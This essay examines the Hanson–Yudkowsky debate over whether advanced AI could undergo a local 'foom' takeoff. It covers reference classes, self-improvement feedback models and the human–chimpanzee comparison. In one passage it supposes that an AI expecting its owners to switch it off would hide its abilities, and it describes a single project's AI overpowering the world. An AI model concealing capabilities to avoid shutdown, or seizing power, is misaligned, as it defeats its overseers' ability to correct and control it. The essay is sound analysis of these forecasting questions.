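# Is the claim that a new technology will be unlike anything since life or humans more than a strong intuition?

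## The claim and the two ways of judging it

Some forecasters expect the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence to be on the scale of the origin of life or of the first humans, and conclude that ordinary inventions are a poor guide to it. Sceptics answer that this expectation comes from a strong intuition about what intelligence is, and that the record of recent technologies is the better guide. Both sides still draw on a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the posts in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

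In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson, an economist and former computer researcher, predicted that growth in the world economy would speed up by more than it had with farming or industry. World output was doubling about every fifteen years, and he expected it to start doubling every week to month. He argued that labour, which earns about two thirds of all income in rich countries, is the only thing in permanently short supply. A machine that did most mental work as well as a person, and that a factory could copy in bulk, would end that shortage, even if it were no cleverer than people. Hanson guessed that the first such machines would be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, and that they were two to six decades away.

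Yudkowsky was thinking of a different kind of machine, an AI that programmers write directly and that then works on its own design, so that each improvement makes it better at finding the next. He expected this process either to stall or, past some threshold, to improve the AI faster and faster. He credited the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In a comment under one of Hanson's posts, he said he would compare this step with nothing "except the dawn of life", which he saw as the last time a wholly new kind of search for good designs had begun. Later retellings tend to omit that he was comparing only the size of the two events and did not think anyone could extrapolate from one to the other.

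### Three claims that people run together

Words such as "explosion" and "takeoff" refer to at least three different claims, and people regularly use evidence about one to judge another.

- A *growth-rate transition* is a lasting change in how fast the world economy grows, as happened with farming and with industry.
- A *jump ahead of trend* is an advance that puts one measure of a technology many years beyond where its past trend would have placed it.
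- A *local takeoff*, or "foom", is one project's AI going in a short time from weak to stronger than the rest of the world. Hanson's post *Foom Update*, from May 2022, gives the time as days to weeks.

The Industrial Revolution was a growth-rate transition without either of the others. By the estimates Hanson used, the doubling time of world output fell from about 900 years to about 15. Yet it is hard to say when the transition happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows British output over the period as a smooth exponential with no visible break. The gains also didn't all go to one project, or even one country. Britain started the process but, according to Hanson's June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal on the rest of the world.

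The atomic bomb is the standard example of a jump. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Yudkowsky points out that no slightly worse nuclear bomb came first as a warning, and that the first one could already destroy a city. But the bomb did not shift world growth to a new rate. Hanson's article describes growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady, with no particular technology leaving much of a "fingerprint" on the figures. Nor did the United States outgrow the rest of the world, and it lost its monopoly on the weapon in 1949.

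A local takeoff without the other two can only be illustrated with an imaginary example, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* supplies most of one. It imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes, although the IQ has tripled in both years. Economic growth figures might give no warning either, because regulators can keep the earlier, weaker systems off the market, and a system that expects its owners to switch it off has a reason to hide what it can do. Whether output would stay flat after such a takeover would depend on what the winner wanted. If the winner had no interest in producing more, there would be no growth-rate transition.

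"Gradual" can also mislead, because a gradual change can still be very large. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up the gradualist side from Hanson, expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That counts as a slow takeoff in this debate, though it would be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy.

### Where the two agreed and where they split

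On 18 November 2008, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven things on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree. Machine intelligence would be a development of "almost unprecedented impact and risk". It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. Both direct coding and brain emulation could produce it, and some people should already be working out how to make such machines "friendly", meaning that their goals are safe. Many people say silly things about the subject, and one should ignore them rather than believe the opposite.

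The remaining two points concern method, and in them Hanson concedes more to Yudkowsky than his reputation for relying on trends would suggest. He granted that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy, and that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so". The two men therefore did not disagree because one trusted history and the other ignored it.

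Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over whether emulation or direct coding would succeed first. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". The second figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, and it is only a lower bound. In his reply, printed in the book, Yudkowsky objected to getting credit for the idea but did not address the number.

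Both figures are about a local takeoff, not about growth, where Hanson's own forecast was among the most dramatic. Local takeoff was also the subject when the two debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) records the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. Hanson thought this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such votes.

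### Outside view, inside view and reference class

The numbers reflected a disagreement about how to forecast something that has not happened before. Hanson took his terms from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An *inside view* forecasts a case by reasoning about its own causes and parts, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely sequence of events. An *outside view* forecasts it from how similar past cases, called the *reference class*, turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the weeks for plumbing, tiling and cupboards, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The outside view usually gives the better forecast. Hanson complained that nearly all writing about machine intelligence took the inside view, and that people forget how quickly errors accumulate when they reason about details.

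Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view wins for kitchen projects and other cases where new problems have similar causes to past ones and planners are habitually too optimistic. But he held that it breaks down when the underlying causes change, because people then argue about which past cases count as similar. He thought the best method available then was the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support heavily favors one side. Hanson replied that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always make sense of it with ideas we collected from older things. But when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his own series of past transitions failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of that somewhere between a quarter and a half.

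Hanson's reference class in 2008 consisted of the arrival of humans, farming and industry, with animal brains as a more doubtful fourth. Later versions of the sceptical argument used a different class. An outside view based on Hanson's cases predicts an enormous event. It counted against Yudkowsky only because, in Hanson's account, the first mover's advantage had shrunk with each transition.

Recent technology came into the 2008 debate mainly through the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson argued that if any small group was going to improve its way to dominance, it should have been this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky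 found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

Hanson made the general comparison with technology later. In February 2019, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he called a local takeoff unlikely because innovation is rarely that "lumpy", meaning that progress seldom comes in a few large advances. In June 2022, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he started from the scenario that treats AI most like "energy" or "transport". In that scenario, many suppliers compete at similar prices, abilities rise no faster than customers can use them, and machines displace people slowly, one task at a time. He allowed that breakthroughs happen within narrow fields, but argued that they average out into smoother progress over a field as broad as all mental work. One team could leap past everyone else across that whole field only if being better at thinking had a "lumpy conceptual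 essence", which he did not find plausible.

The outside view's forecast depends heavily on the reference class. With farming and industry in the class, the forecast is an economy that doubles every few weeks, while with energy and transport it is something close to business as usual. The Astral Codex Ten essay calls the argument that tends to follow "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's analogy with one of its own.

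*Foom Update* found nothing in AI progress in the years before 2022 that made a local takeoff more likely. The new systems did almost nothing to improve themselves, and the best were not far ahead of the second and third best. But by early 2026, according to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, many experts had suddenly begun to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

### The sceptical argument in steps

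Put as strongly as possible, the case for trusting the record of technology goes like this.

1. Recent technologies advanced gradually and left growth rates much as they were.
2. A forecast that departs from this record needs support.
3. The support on offer is a *concept intuition*: a confident judgement about what a thing would do, drawn from what its concept seems to imply and not from observed cases.
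4. Concept intuitions about things far from experience are weak evidence.

So the record should set the forecast.

Hanson, the best-known source for this argument, makes most of its points in his later posts, but the argument is more sceptical than he is. He never gave up his forecast of a growth-rate transition, so he would not accept the conclusion as it stands.

Premise 1 claims that technologies rarely jump ahead of trend, and that even important technologies don't change the rate of growth. The atomic bomb is an exception to the first claim but not the second. The section on jumps ahead of trend tests the first claim, and the section on general-purpose technologies discusses the second. Hanson offered a reason to expect both. A tractor has thousands of parts and an economy has far more, so even a very large improvement in one part improves the whole only a little.

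Premise 2 is open to dispute because of the words "this record". Someone who starts with humans, farming and industry has a different record, and on that record the forecast of steady growth seems to be the surprising one that needs support. Few people would reject the premise if it said only that surprising forecasts need support. The sections on which past events count as comparisons and on growth-rate transitions test this premise.

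Premise 3 is a factual claim about what the other side has offered, and that side denies it. Yudkowsky thought he was describing causes. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, also on Astral Codex Ten, replies that the case requires intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. On the sceptical side, Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity at all. The next two sections test premise 3 by examining the comparison with the origin of life and the objection to it. The section on automating research also tests the premise, since such automation would be a different and more measurable kind of support.

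The section on earlier forecasts tests premise 4 against the record of such judgements. The premise may also count against the opposing view, since the thought that AI must behave like energy or transport because it too is a "technology" can itself be a judgement drawn from a concept.

There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Weak evidence should still move a forecast, but whether it moves it far enough depends on the size of the change needed. At their closest, the 2008 estimates were 1% for Hanson and 10% for Yudkowsky, or odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. To get from Hanson's figure to Yudkowsky's, someone would need evidence eleven times as likely if Yudkowsky were right as if he were wrong. An intuition about a concept would have to be quite reliable to justify that change. A causal argument with some independent backing might justify it more easily, which is why premise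 3 matters so much.

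## The case for comparing machine intelligence with the origin of life

Yudkowsky reached back to the dawn of life because of a theory about how complicated, useful things come to exist at all. Most of it is in his 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He holds that very few kinds of process have ever produced such things, and that each new kind changed what could exist. The steps rest on different kinds of support:

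1. Before anything could copy itself, the universe contained no cumulative search. (Observation.)
2. Natural selection was the first cumulative search, and it produced things that chance would never have produced. (Observation.)
3. Human brains, linked by language, find good designs far faster than natural selection does. (The speed is an observation. How much of it comes from better brains is a causal inference.)
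4. In both cases the process doing the searching stayed almost the same while its products improved. (Observation, with exceptions that Yudkowsky admits.)
5. An AI that redesigned itself would change the searching process every time it found something better. (Causal inference.)
6. Its progress would therefore either stall or explode. (Causal inference, and one that treats intelligence as a single quantity that feeds its own growth.)

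### Search and small targets

Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you jumble the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get anything that travels. The less likely a random choice is to do as well as a given design, the more optimization that design represents.

Yudkowsky measures in bits how small a share of the possibilities would do as well as a given result, with each bit halving that share. If 4 designs out of 1,024 do the job, a random pick succeeds about once in 256 tries. That is eight bits, since 256 is 2 to the power of 8. Forty bits corresponds to about a trillion tries. At a thousand bits, Yudkowsky would not expect chance to produce a single example in the whole universe.

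If a door opens only when forty switches are all in the right position, someone trying random settings will need about a trillion attempts. If a lamp also glows a little brighter for each correct switch, they can flip the switches one at a time, keep each change that brightens the lamp, and open the door after trying each switch once. This is cumulative search, in which every attempt starts from the best result so far. Without the lamp, there are no partial successes to keep, and the search again takes about a trillion attempts. So a forecast about a powerful new kind of search also assumes that the problems it will face offer partial successes along the way.

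In "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky describes the universe before life as having no search process that tried variations on earlier successes. A star that burned longer or brighter passed nothing on to the next star. Stars did lead to planets, and planets to pools where larger molecules could form, so the odds of what would form shifted a little over time.

The first replicator changed that. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that its chance of forming was 1 in 10³⁰. If it then made ten billion copies of itself, the chance of coming across one would rise to 1 in 10²⁰. He thinks the copying errors mattered much more than this increase. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common, and their own errors produced further variations. The "takeover" of the title is that every living thing that now acts on the world descends from that small clump of atoms,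 not from the mountains around it.

Hanson replied that he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about anything important in this history. He was right that they agreed on the history. The open question is what we can infer from it about the next event.

Yudkowsky admits that if he had watched the first replicator with only the earlier universe as a guide, he might have expected it to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop. The example shows that extrapolating from the past would have failed to predict life. But it seems that reasoning about causes might well have failed too, so the example gives little reason to think that people can recognise such an event in advance. We also know about this replicator because it succeeded, and any promising chemistry that failed left no record to compare it with.

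### From brains to a search that changes itself

Animal brains existed for hundreds of millions of years without changing much outside their own species. A cat learns all its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to do the other's job. Humans can do both, and language and writing let them build on what others worked out before them.

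Natural selection is very slow compared with human design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses standard formulas from population genetics to calculate that a mutation giving its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population of half a million, and takes about 875 generations if it does.

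Even so, Yudkowsky thinks selection and human thought share an important feature, which is that each improved other things while changing little itself. Selection produced ever more elaborate animals, but the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection stayed much the same. Humans produced ever better science with roughly the brains of the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls what does the improving the "meta level" and what gets improved the "object level", and he describes the meta level in both cases as protected.

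Cells, DNA and sex were exceptions because they changed how selection itself worked, as were writing and science, which changed how people think. He thinks such changes were rare, and that writing and science had only a shallow effect on the brain. A self-improving AI would have no such protection. If it found a better way to store memories, it could install that method in itself and use it to look for the next improvement. I. J. Good had reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines.

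Yudkowsky compares the size of the change with the origin of life rather than the arrival of humans, because human brains could not rewrite themselves any more than natural selection could. Brains were a new and much faster way to search, but on his account a self-improving AI would break a pattern that has held since the first replicator.

Hanson tried to test this scheme against the past. He reasoned that if it is right, the greatest speedups should come with a new kind of searcher, and the next greatest with changes to how a searcher works, such as sex or writing. He took five dramatic events from the fossil record: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single-celled organisms with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and the first animals. Perhaps two of the five changed how selection works, and none introduced a new searcher.

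Yudkowsky answered that fossils are a poor measure of how fast selection finds improvements. If wolves evolve to hunt better but need more food, there may even be fewer wolves. He also argued that an innovation can be huge without altering the search, by opening up a rich new region for the old search to explore. Both points seem fair to me as biology, but they leave very little in the fossil record that could count against the scheme. Hanson made the same objection, saying that Yudkowsky needed other data if he couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that he needed only a loose fit because he was asking only easy questions, such as whether the curves would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff.

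### Why the curve should be flat or explosive

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of an intelligence explosion is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission set off. The reaction levels off if *k* is below one and keeps growing if *k* is above one. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

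For an AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose someone runs it on itself and it becomes 20% faster. With the time saved, it finds a few more speedups, which bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so *k* is 0.2.

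His other example is a real program from the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for finding new rules. It became champion at a space-war game without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, even though Lenat was helping it. So in 2008 there was a precedent among machines for the flat outcome but not for the explosive one.

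Yudkowsky also put the point as an equation. If you spend the interest on a bond, your total receipts grow in a straight line. If you reinvest it, the growth depends on what you already have, and you get compound interest. He did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving equations like this. Still, a simple one shows what his claim depends on. Let *y* be the system's ability, starting at 1, and let it grow each year at the rate

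dy/dt = 0.1 × yᵖ

The exponent *p* sets how strongly present ability speeds up further progress.

| Exponent *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 36 times the start after a century |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | about 22,000 times the start after a century |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | grows without limit as year 20 approaches |

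Yudkowsky's claim still holds in part, because growth at a constant percentage rate requires an exponent of exactly one, and a new kind of system would have that exponent only by coincidence. He calls this narrow condition the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

With an exponent between zero and one, ability still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Much of that range would look like ordinary progress. Growth would stall only if something else limited it, such as a fixed stock of improvements that runs out, as it did for the compiler.

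Explosive growth also need not come soon. If the 0.1 in the equation were 0.001, the curve with an exponent of 1.5 would shoot upwards after about 2,000 years rather than 20. In 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that some AIs might need centuries, but argued that they wouldn't matter because a faster project that started later would overtake them. His argument is good if at least one workable design is fast.

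About 0.6% of the reactor's neutrons came out late, and this delay kept the doubling time at two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares the prompt neutrons to an AI rewriting its own code and the late ones to building new chip factories. He expects an AI to make large gains from code and existing computers before it needs any new factories.

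#### What evolution implies about the exponent

Yudkowsky's evidence for strong feedback comes from human evolution. He argues that selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, while brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. If natural selection could produce such returns without foresight, he reasons, a mind that improves itself should do far better, because each improvement would also speed up the search for the next.

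Suppose that ability rises with the total effort spent so far, raised to some power *a*, and that once the loop closes, each year's effort is proportional to current ability. The exponent *p* in the equation is then 2 − 1/*a*. If doubling total effort doubles ability, *a* and *p* are both 1, which gives ordinary compound growth. An explosion requires better than proportional returns, such as an *a* of 2, which gives the bottom row of the table. An *a* of two thirds gives the top row.

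The conclusion depends on whether evolution's returns were proportional or better than proportional. Brain size in the human line seems to have grown at an accelerating rate, but Yudkowsky grants that selection on brains may simply have grown stronger over time. In that case, strictly proportional returns would explain the record, and the exponent in this simple model would be one, which falls in the keyhole.

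He has other reasons to expect better returns for engineers than for evolution. Engineers can work toward a distant design, while natural selection requires each step to be an advantage, which is why it has hardly ever produced a freely turning wheel. Compound growth can also be very fast. An AI whose ability doubled every week would be growing at a steady exponential rate, but its progress would not be gradual. The evolutionary record is consistent with rapid growth, but it doesn't rule out all the possibilities between flat and explosive growth.

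All of this uses one number, *y*, for everything that makes an AI better at improving itself. Sceptics deny that intelligence is a single quantity, an objection covered in the next section. Even if it is, the work may depend on things that faster thinking doesn't speed up. Yudkowsky points out that particle physicists who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for their accelerators, though he expects a fast-thinking AI to get around such limits by building better tools. Economists use models of automated research to try to estimate more directly how much of the work can speed up.

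### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees is a separate argument that does not depend on a machine rewriting itself. Humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago and still share most of their DNA. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same large-scale anatomy. Yet humans have learned to farm and travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done neither. If a modest change in the brain had such a large effect once, another modest change might also have a large effect.

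In 2008 Yudkowsky said that the gap "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, but that it could also be the sum of many changes, each leading to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* draws firmer conclusions, but they are narrower than people often suppose.

First, greater intelligence did not require vastly more hardware. Over five million years, brain wiring improved while brain size grew only fourfold. This counts against any theory that each modest gain in thinking needs many times more computing power than the one before.

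Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19% instead of 20%. If extra thinking had been worth little, brains would have shrunk over time as such savings spread. They grew, so he concludes that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worth having. He admits that none of this gives a figure for the returns.

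His third point is that if each advance in intelligence had been much harder than the last, other species should have been close behind the leader. Many animals are poisonous, and none has a far better poison than all the others, but only one species has language and technology.

Yudkowsky himself sets out the best objection, which is that perhaps most of the human advantage comes from large numbers of people sharing what they know, something chimpanzees hardly do. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Even if a thousand people who pass on 1% of what they learn might beat a hundred million who pass on nothing, a thousand who pass on everything wouldn't necessarily beat a hundred million who pass on 1%.

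He replies that humans are a very young species and are unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. For example, they can't copy a skill straight from one head to another, or add more brain when a problem needs it. He also doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even with a device that passed skills directly between them. That sounds right to me, but nobody has observed it, so this part of the argument depends on a judgement about what a chimpanzee mind could do. He grants that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from growth records.

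In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain. He did not see clear differences in the brain's architecture. On this view, the brain changes mattered so much because they let culture start to accumulate. An AI might accumulate knowledge much better than people do, but it would not be the first to do so.

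Hanson also argued in 2008 that chimpanzees never caught up with humans because useful genes rarely cross between species, so humans' genetic improvements could spread only as humans themselves spread. New ideas, however, spread from person to person through imitation and talk, and he asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs in the same way. This is a strong argument against one project getting far ahead of the rest, but it doesn't limit how far AIs as a group could get ahead of people.

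I don't think anatomy can settle this. Hanson told AI Impacts that important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. But Yudkowsky doesn't claim there are any large ones, and he too describes the human brain as looking much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with some adjustments. They agree that the visible change was small but disagree about whether its large effect came from better individual thinking or from the start of culture. Since the two arrived together, and only once, we can't easily separate their effects by looking at humans.

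### What biologists count as a major transition

Biologists have their own list of the great changes in the history of life, and they did not draw it up with machines in mind. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named eight:

- Copying molecules came together inside compartments.
- Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
- DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had both stored information and done chemical work.
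- Cells with a nucleus arose from simpler cells.
- Sexual populations arose from asexual ones.
- Animals, plants and fungi arose from single-celled organisms.
- Some solitary animals began to live in colonies with sterile workers.
- Human societies with language arose from primate groups.

Two themes connect most of these. In many of them, things that once reproduced independently could later reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Others changed how life stores information and passes it on. Neither theme concerns how well a process finds designs, and the list has no separate entry for brains. It includes humans because of language and society, which fits Hanson's emphasis on culture better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on the brain.

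The difference is clearest for the cell with a nucleus. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry include it partly because bacteria that once lived on their own became permanent parts of it. Yudkowsky, reviewing a similar list in 2008, dismissed it with "Meh, so what" because it did not change how selection works. He used sex as his model case of a change to the search itself.

Machine intelligence would fit the test of reproduction poorly. People do not need machines in order to have children, and an AI that people build and copy has not given up an earlier independent life. It fits the test of information better. A program can pass everything it has learned to an exact copy, whereas a person cannot pass on everything they know through genes or language. But ordinary computers already made exact copying possible, and a biologist who applied the test loosely might count writing as well. By that standard,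 AI would belong to a transition that began before it. Even if AI clearly met the tests, that would not make it comparable in size to the origin of life, because the list does not measure how large each transition was.

### "Since life" and "since humans"

In Yudkowsky's argument, "the biggest thing since life" and "the biggest thing since humans" need different evidence, though people often use them as if they differed only in emphasis. "Since life" depends on the claim that a self-improving AI would break a pattern that held for both natural selection and human thought. That claim would fail if AIs were brilliant but could not do much to improve themselves. The chimpanzee comparison would not support it, because human brains never rewrote themselves.

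The claim that machine intelligence will be unlike anything since humans requires less than the claim that it will be unlike anything since life. It could be true if machines exceeded people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees, regardless of who designed them. It could also be true even if no machine were smarter than a person, if copying skilled minds in bulk transformed the world as much as language and culture did. Hanson's emulations are an example of such copied minds.

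## The objection that the case rests on an intuition about a concept

The equation for self-improvement combined everything that makes an AI better at improving itself into one number, *y*. Hanson's main objection is that this number may not measure anything. To him, "intelligence" means how well something does mental tasks, averaged over a great many of them. There may be no single thing to improve in a mind, just as a school can raise its average mark only by helping particular pupils with particular subjects.

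Hanson accepts that machines will probably beat people at nearly all mental tasks eventually, but he doubts that one project could find a shortcut to all of them at once.

### The betterness test

*The Betterness Explosion* (Hanson, 2011) makes this point by swapping a word. Suppose someone discovers the basics of a grand theory of "betterness". She uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at working on the theory. After a few rounds of this, she is so good at business, elections or war that she soon owns or rules the world. So it seems very important that the first person to discover the theory be kind.

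Hanson expects readers to find this silly, because "betterness" mostly describes what people want and we have little reason to think that one powerful theory covers everything we call better. He then replaces "betterness" with "intelligence" in the story. He thinks people who worry about an intelligence explosion use the word to mean little more than mental betterness. Making a person or company smarter across the board means improving many useful abilities, which is rarely quick. He wants clearer signs that such a powerful theory exists before he takes the fear very seriously, though he doesn't call the scenario impossible.

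He is arguing against a local takeoff, and he explicitly sets aside the idea that the whole world will get smarter at an increasing rate, much as growth has sped up before. His 2022 remark about a "lumpy conceptual essence", in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, is also about "betterness", but the word "lumpy" adds to the earlier argument. Even if intelligence had an essence, researchers might uncover it in ten thousand small steps, and then no single discovery would give anyone a decisive lead.

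Hanson allows one exception. If a drug leaves someone barely able to think, taking the drug away improves nearly all their mental abilities at once. He limits this to artificial restrictions, but removing any bottleneck that holds back many abilities should have the same effect, whether or not it is artificial. If a lack of computing power held back early AI in this way, adding computing power could improve many of its abilities together, without any grand theory.

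The word swap also proves less than it seems to, because some words that cover varied things turn out to have a common core. In 1930, "calculation" covered adding up accounts, predicting tides and aiming guns, and engineers built different machines for each. A sceptic could have mocked the idea of a "universal calculator" much as Hanson mocks betterness. But in 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any calculation that follows fixed rules. How silly a sentence sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether a common core exists. Later events support Hanson more, because people still had to write the programs for different kinds of calculation, which took decades.

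### The blacksmith who forges an industry

Hanson gave a more vivid version in a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it about in the town square, commanding everyone to bow down. We can see the mistake, because industry sits in thousands of places and took thousands of inventions. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake when they picture one project inventing a superintelligence.

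Hanson's reason is that he sees both brains and software as large collections of modules, each good at something fairly specific. A system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To out-innovate the rest of the world, it would need much better versions of all of them, which he thinks is far more than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says the scenario looks like "a super-villain comic book plot".

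The example shows how easily a singular noun like "industry" or "intelligence" can lead us to imagine a single object. But the man in the year 1000 was right that something enormous was coming, and wrong only about who would have it and how it would arrive. A neighbour who replied that blacksmiths' tools had always improved slowly would have made a bigger mistake. The example therefore supports Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff, but not a sceptic's expectation of business as usual.

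### Hammers and vetted abstractions

Hanson thought that forecasting something new requires abstract concepts, and he advised using ones that have already worked in many other cases. His November 2008 post *Abstraction, Not Analogy* uses a hammer as an example. To work out how hard it hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, you only need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. To judge how it would look on a wall, you consider its texture and colours.

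Each of these descriptions is an *abstraction*, which keeps only the few details that matter for some purpose. A mask with the same colours as the hammer is similar to it if you are decorating a room, but not if you are packing a toolbox. So Hanson saw no point in calling one comparison "deep" and another "superficial" without saying what they were for. To forecast machine minds, he proposed using the abstractions of economists who study innovation and growth. In those terms, he argued, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to that of machine minds.

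Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asking how anyone knows which abstraction to use. Hanson had written that the burden of carrying a hammer in a toolbox depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, because a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very annoying to carry. We notice this by picturing someone trying to pack it. He thought we choose abstractions by thinking about causes, even when we don't notice it. He also thought that grouping AI with farming and industry needed a causal justification, and that using one word for all of them was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

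He also compared two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. You can note that it has killed other people, or that it contains coniine, which stops nerves from working the muscles. The chemical prediction could succeed even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, but it depends on long experience with other organic molecules. A reader commenting on the post asked how much either man thought he knew about the underlying mechanics. The question was fair, because in 2008 nobody understood how minds work nearly as well as chemists understand poisons.

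Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics. His later post *Vet Abstractions* describes some ways to test concepts, such as looking for examples and checking which claims hold in them, or applying two related concepts to the same case and checking whether they agree. He calls the lack of such checking his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. More generally, he thinks educated people trust their abstractions too much. One of his examples is new graduates, who overestimate how productive the concepts they learned at college will make them at work. A few years later they are far more productive, mostly because they have learned the details.

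This is sensible advice, but it matters where the concepts were tested. Hanson himself said in 2008 that vetting is a matter of degree, and that we should also consider how far a new case is from the ones in which a concept proved itself. Economists tested their growth models on economies in which people came up with the ideas. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". Yudkowsky was interested in what happens when someone opens the boxes and changes the designs. Hanson replied that every useful model leaves out almost everything, and that we should ask which omission would mislead us most. For a machine that redesigns its own thinking, an obvious candidate is how the machine thinks.

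A concept can also survive for decades because it is hard to contradict. Yudkowsky's example was "recombinant growth", a theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones. He thought the theory fitted the data but the data did little to constrain it. Similarly, a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −50 and 50 degrees is almost always right because it rules out so little.

### What an intuition about a concept can show

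Even if Hanson is right that the expectation of an intelligence explosion is only an intuition about a concept, that intuition might still be some evidence that one will happen.

Philosophers have long argued about whether intuitions about concepts are evidence, because they often seem to use them that way. In a standard example, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so comes to believe the correct time. Most people say that she doesn't *know* the time, although her belief is true and she has a good reason for it. The philosopher George Bealer argued that judgements like this are evidence. In his view, part of fully understanding a concept is having mostly correct intuitions about what it applies to.

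Experimental philosophers test such claims by asking ordinary people. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of East Asian and of Western background in the United States judged some cases about knowledge differently. If they all had the same concept, at least some of their intuitions had to be wrong. Later studies mostly failed to find the difference, so this evidence against intuitions is weaker than it first appeared. Herman Cappelen raises a different objection in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), arguing that philosophers rarely rely on intuitions. They may write "intuitively", but they usually go on to give an argument, and readers should judge that argument.

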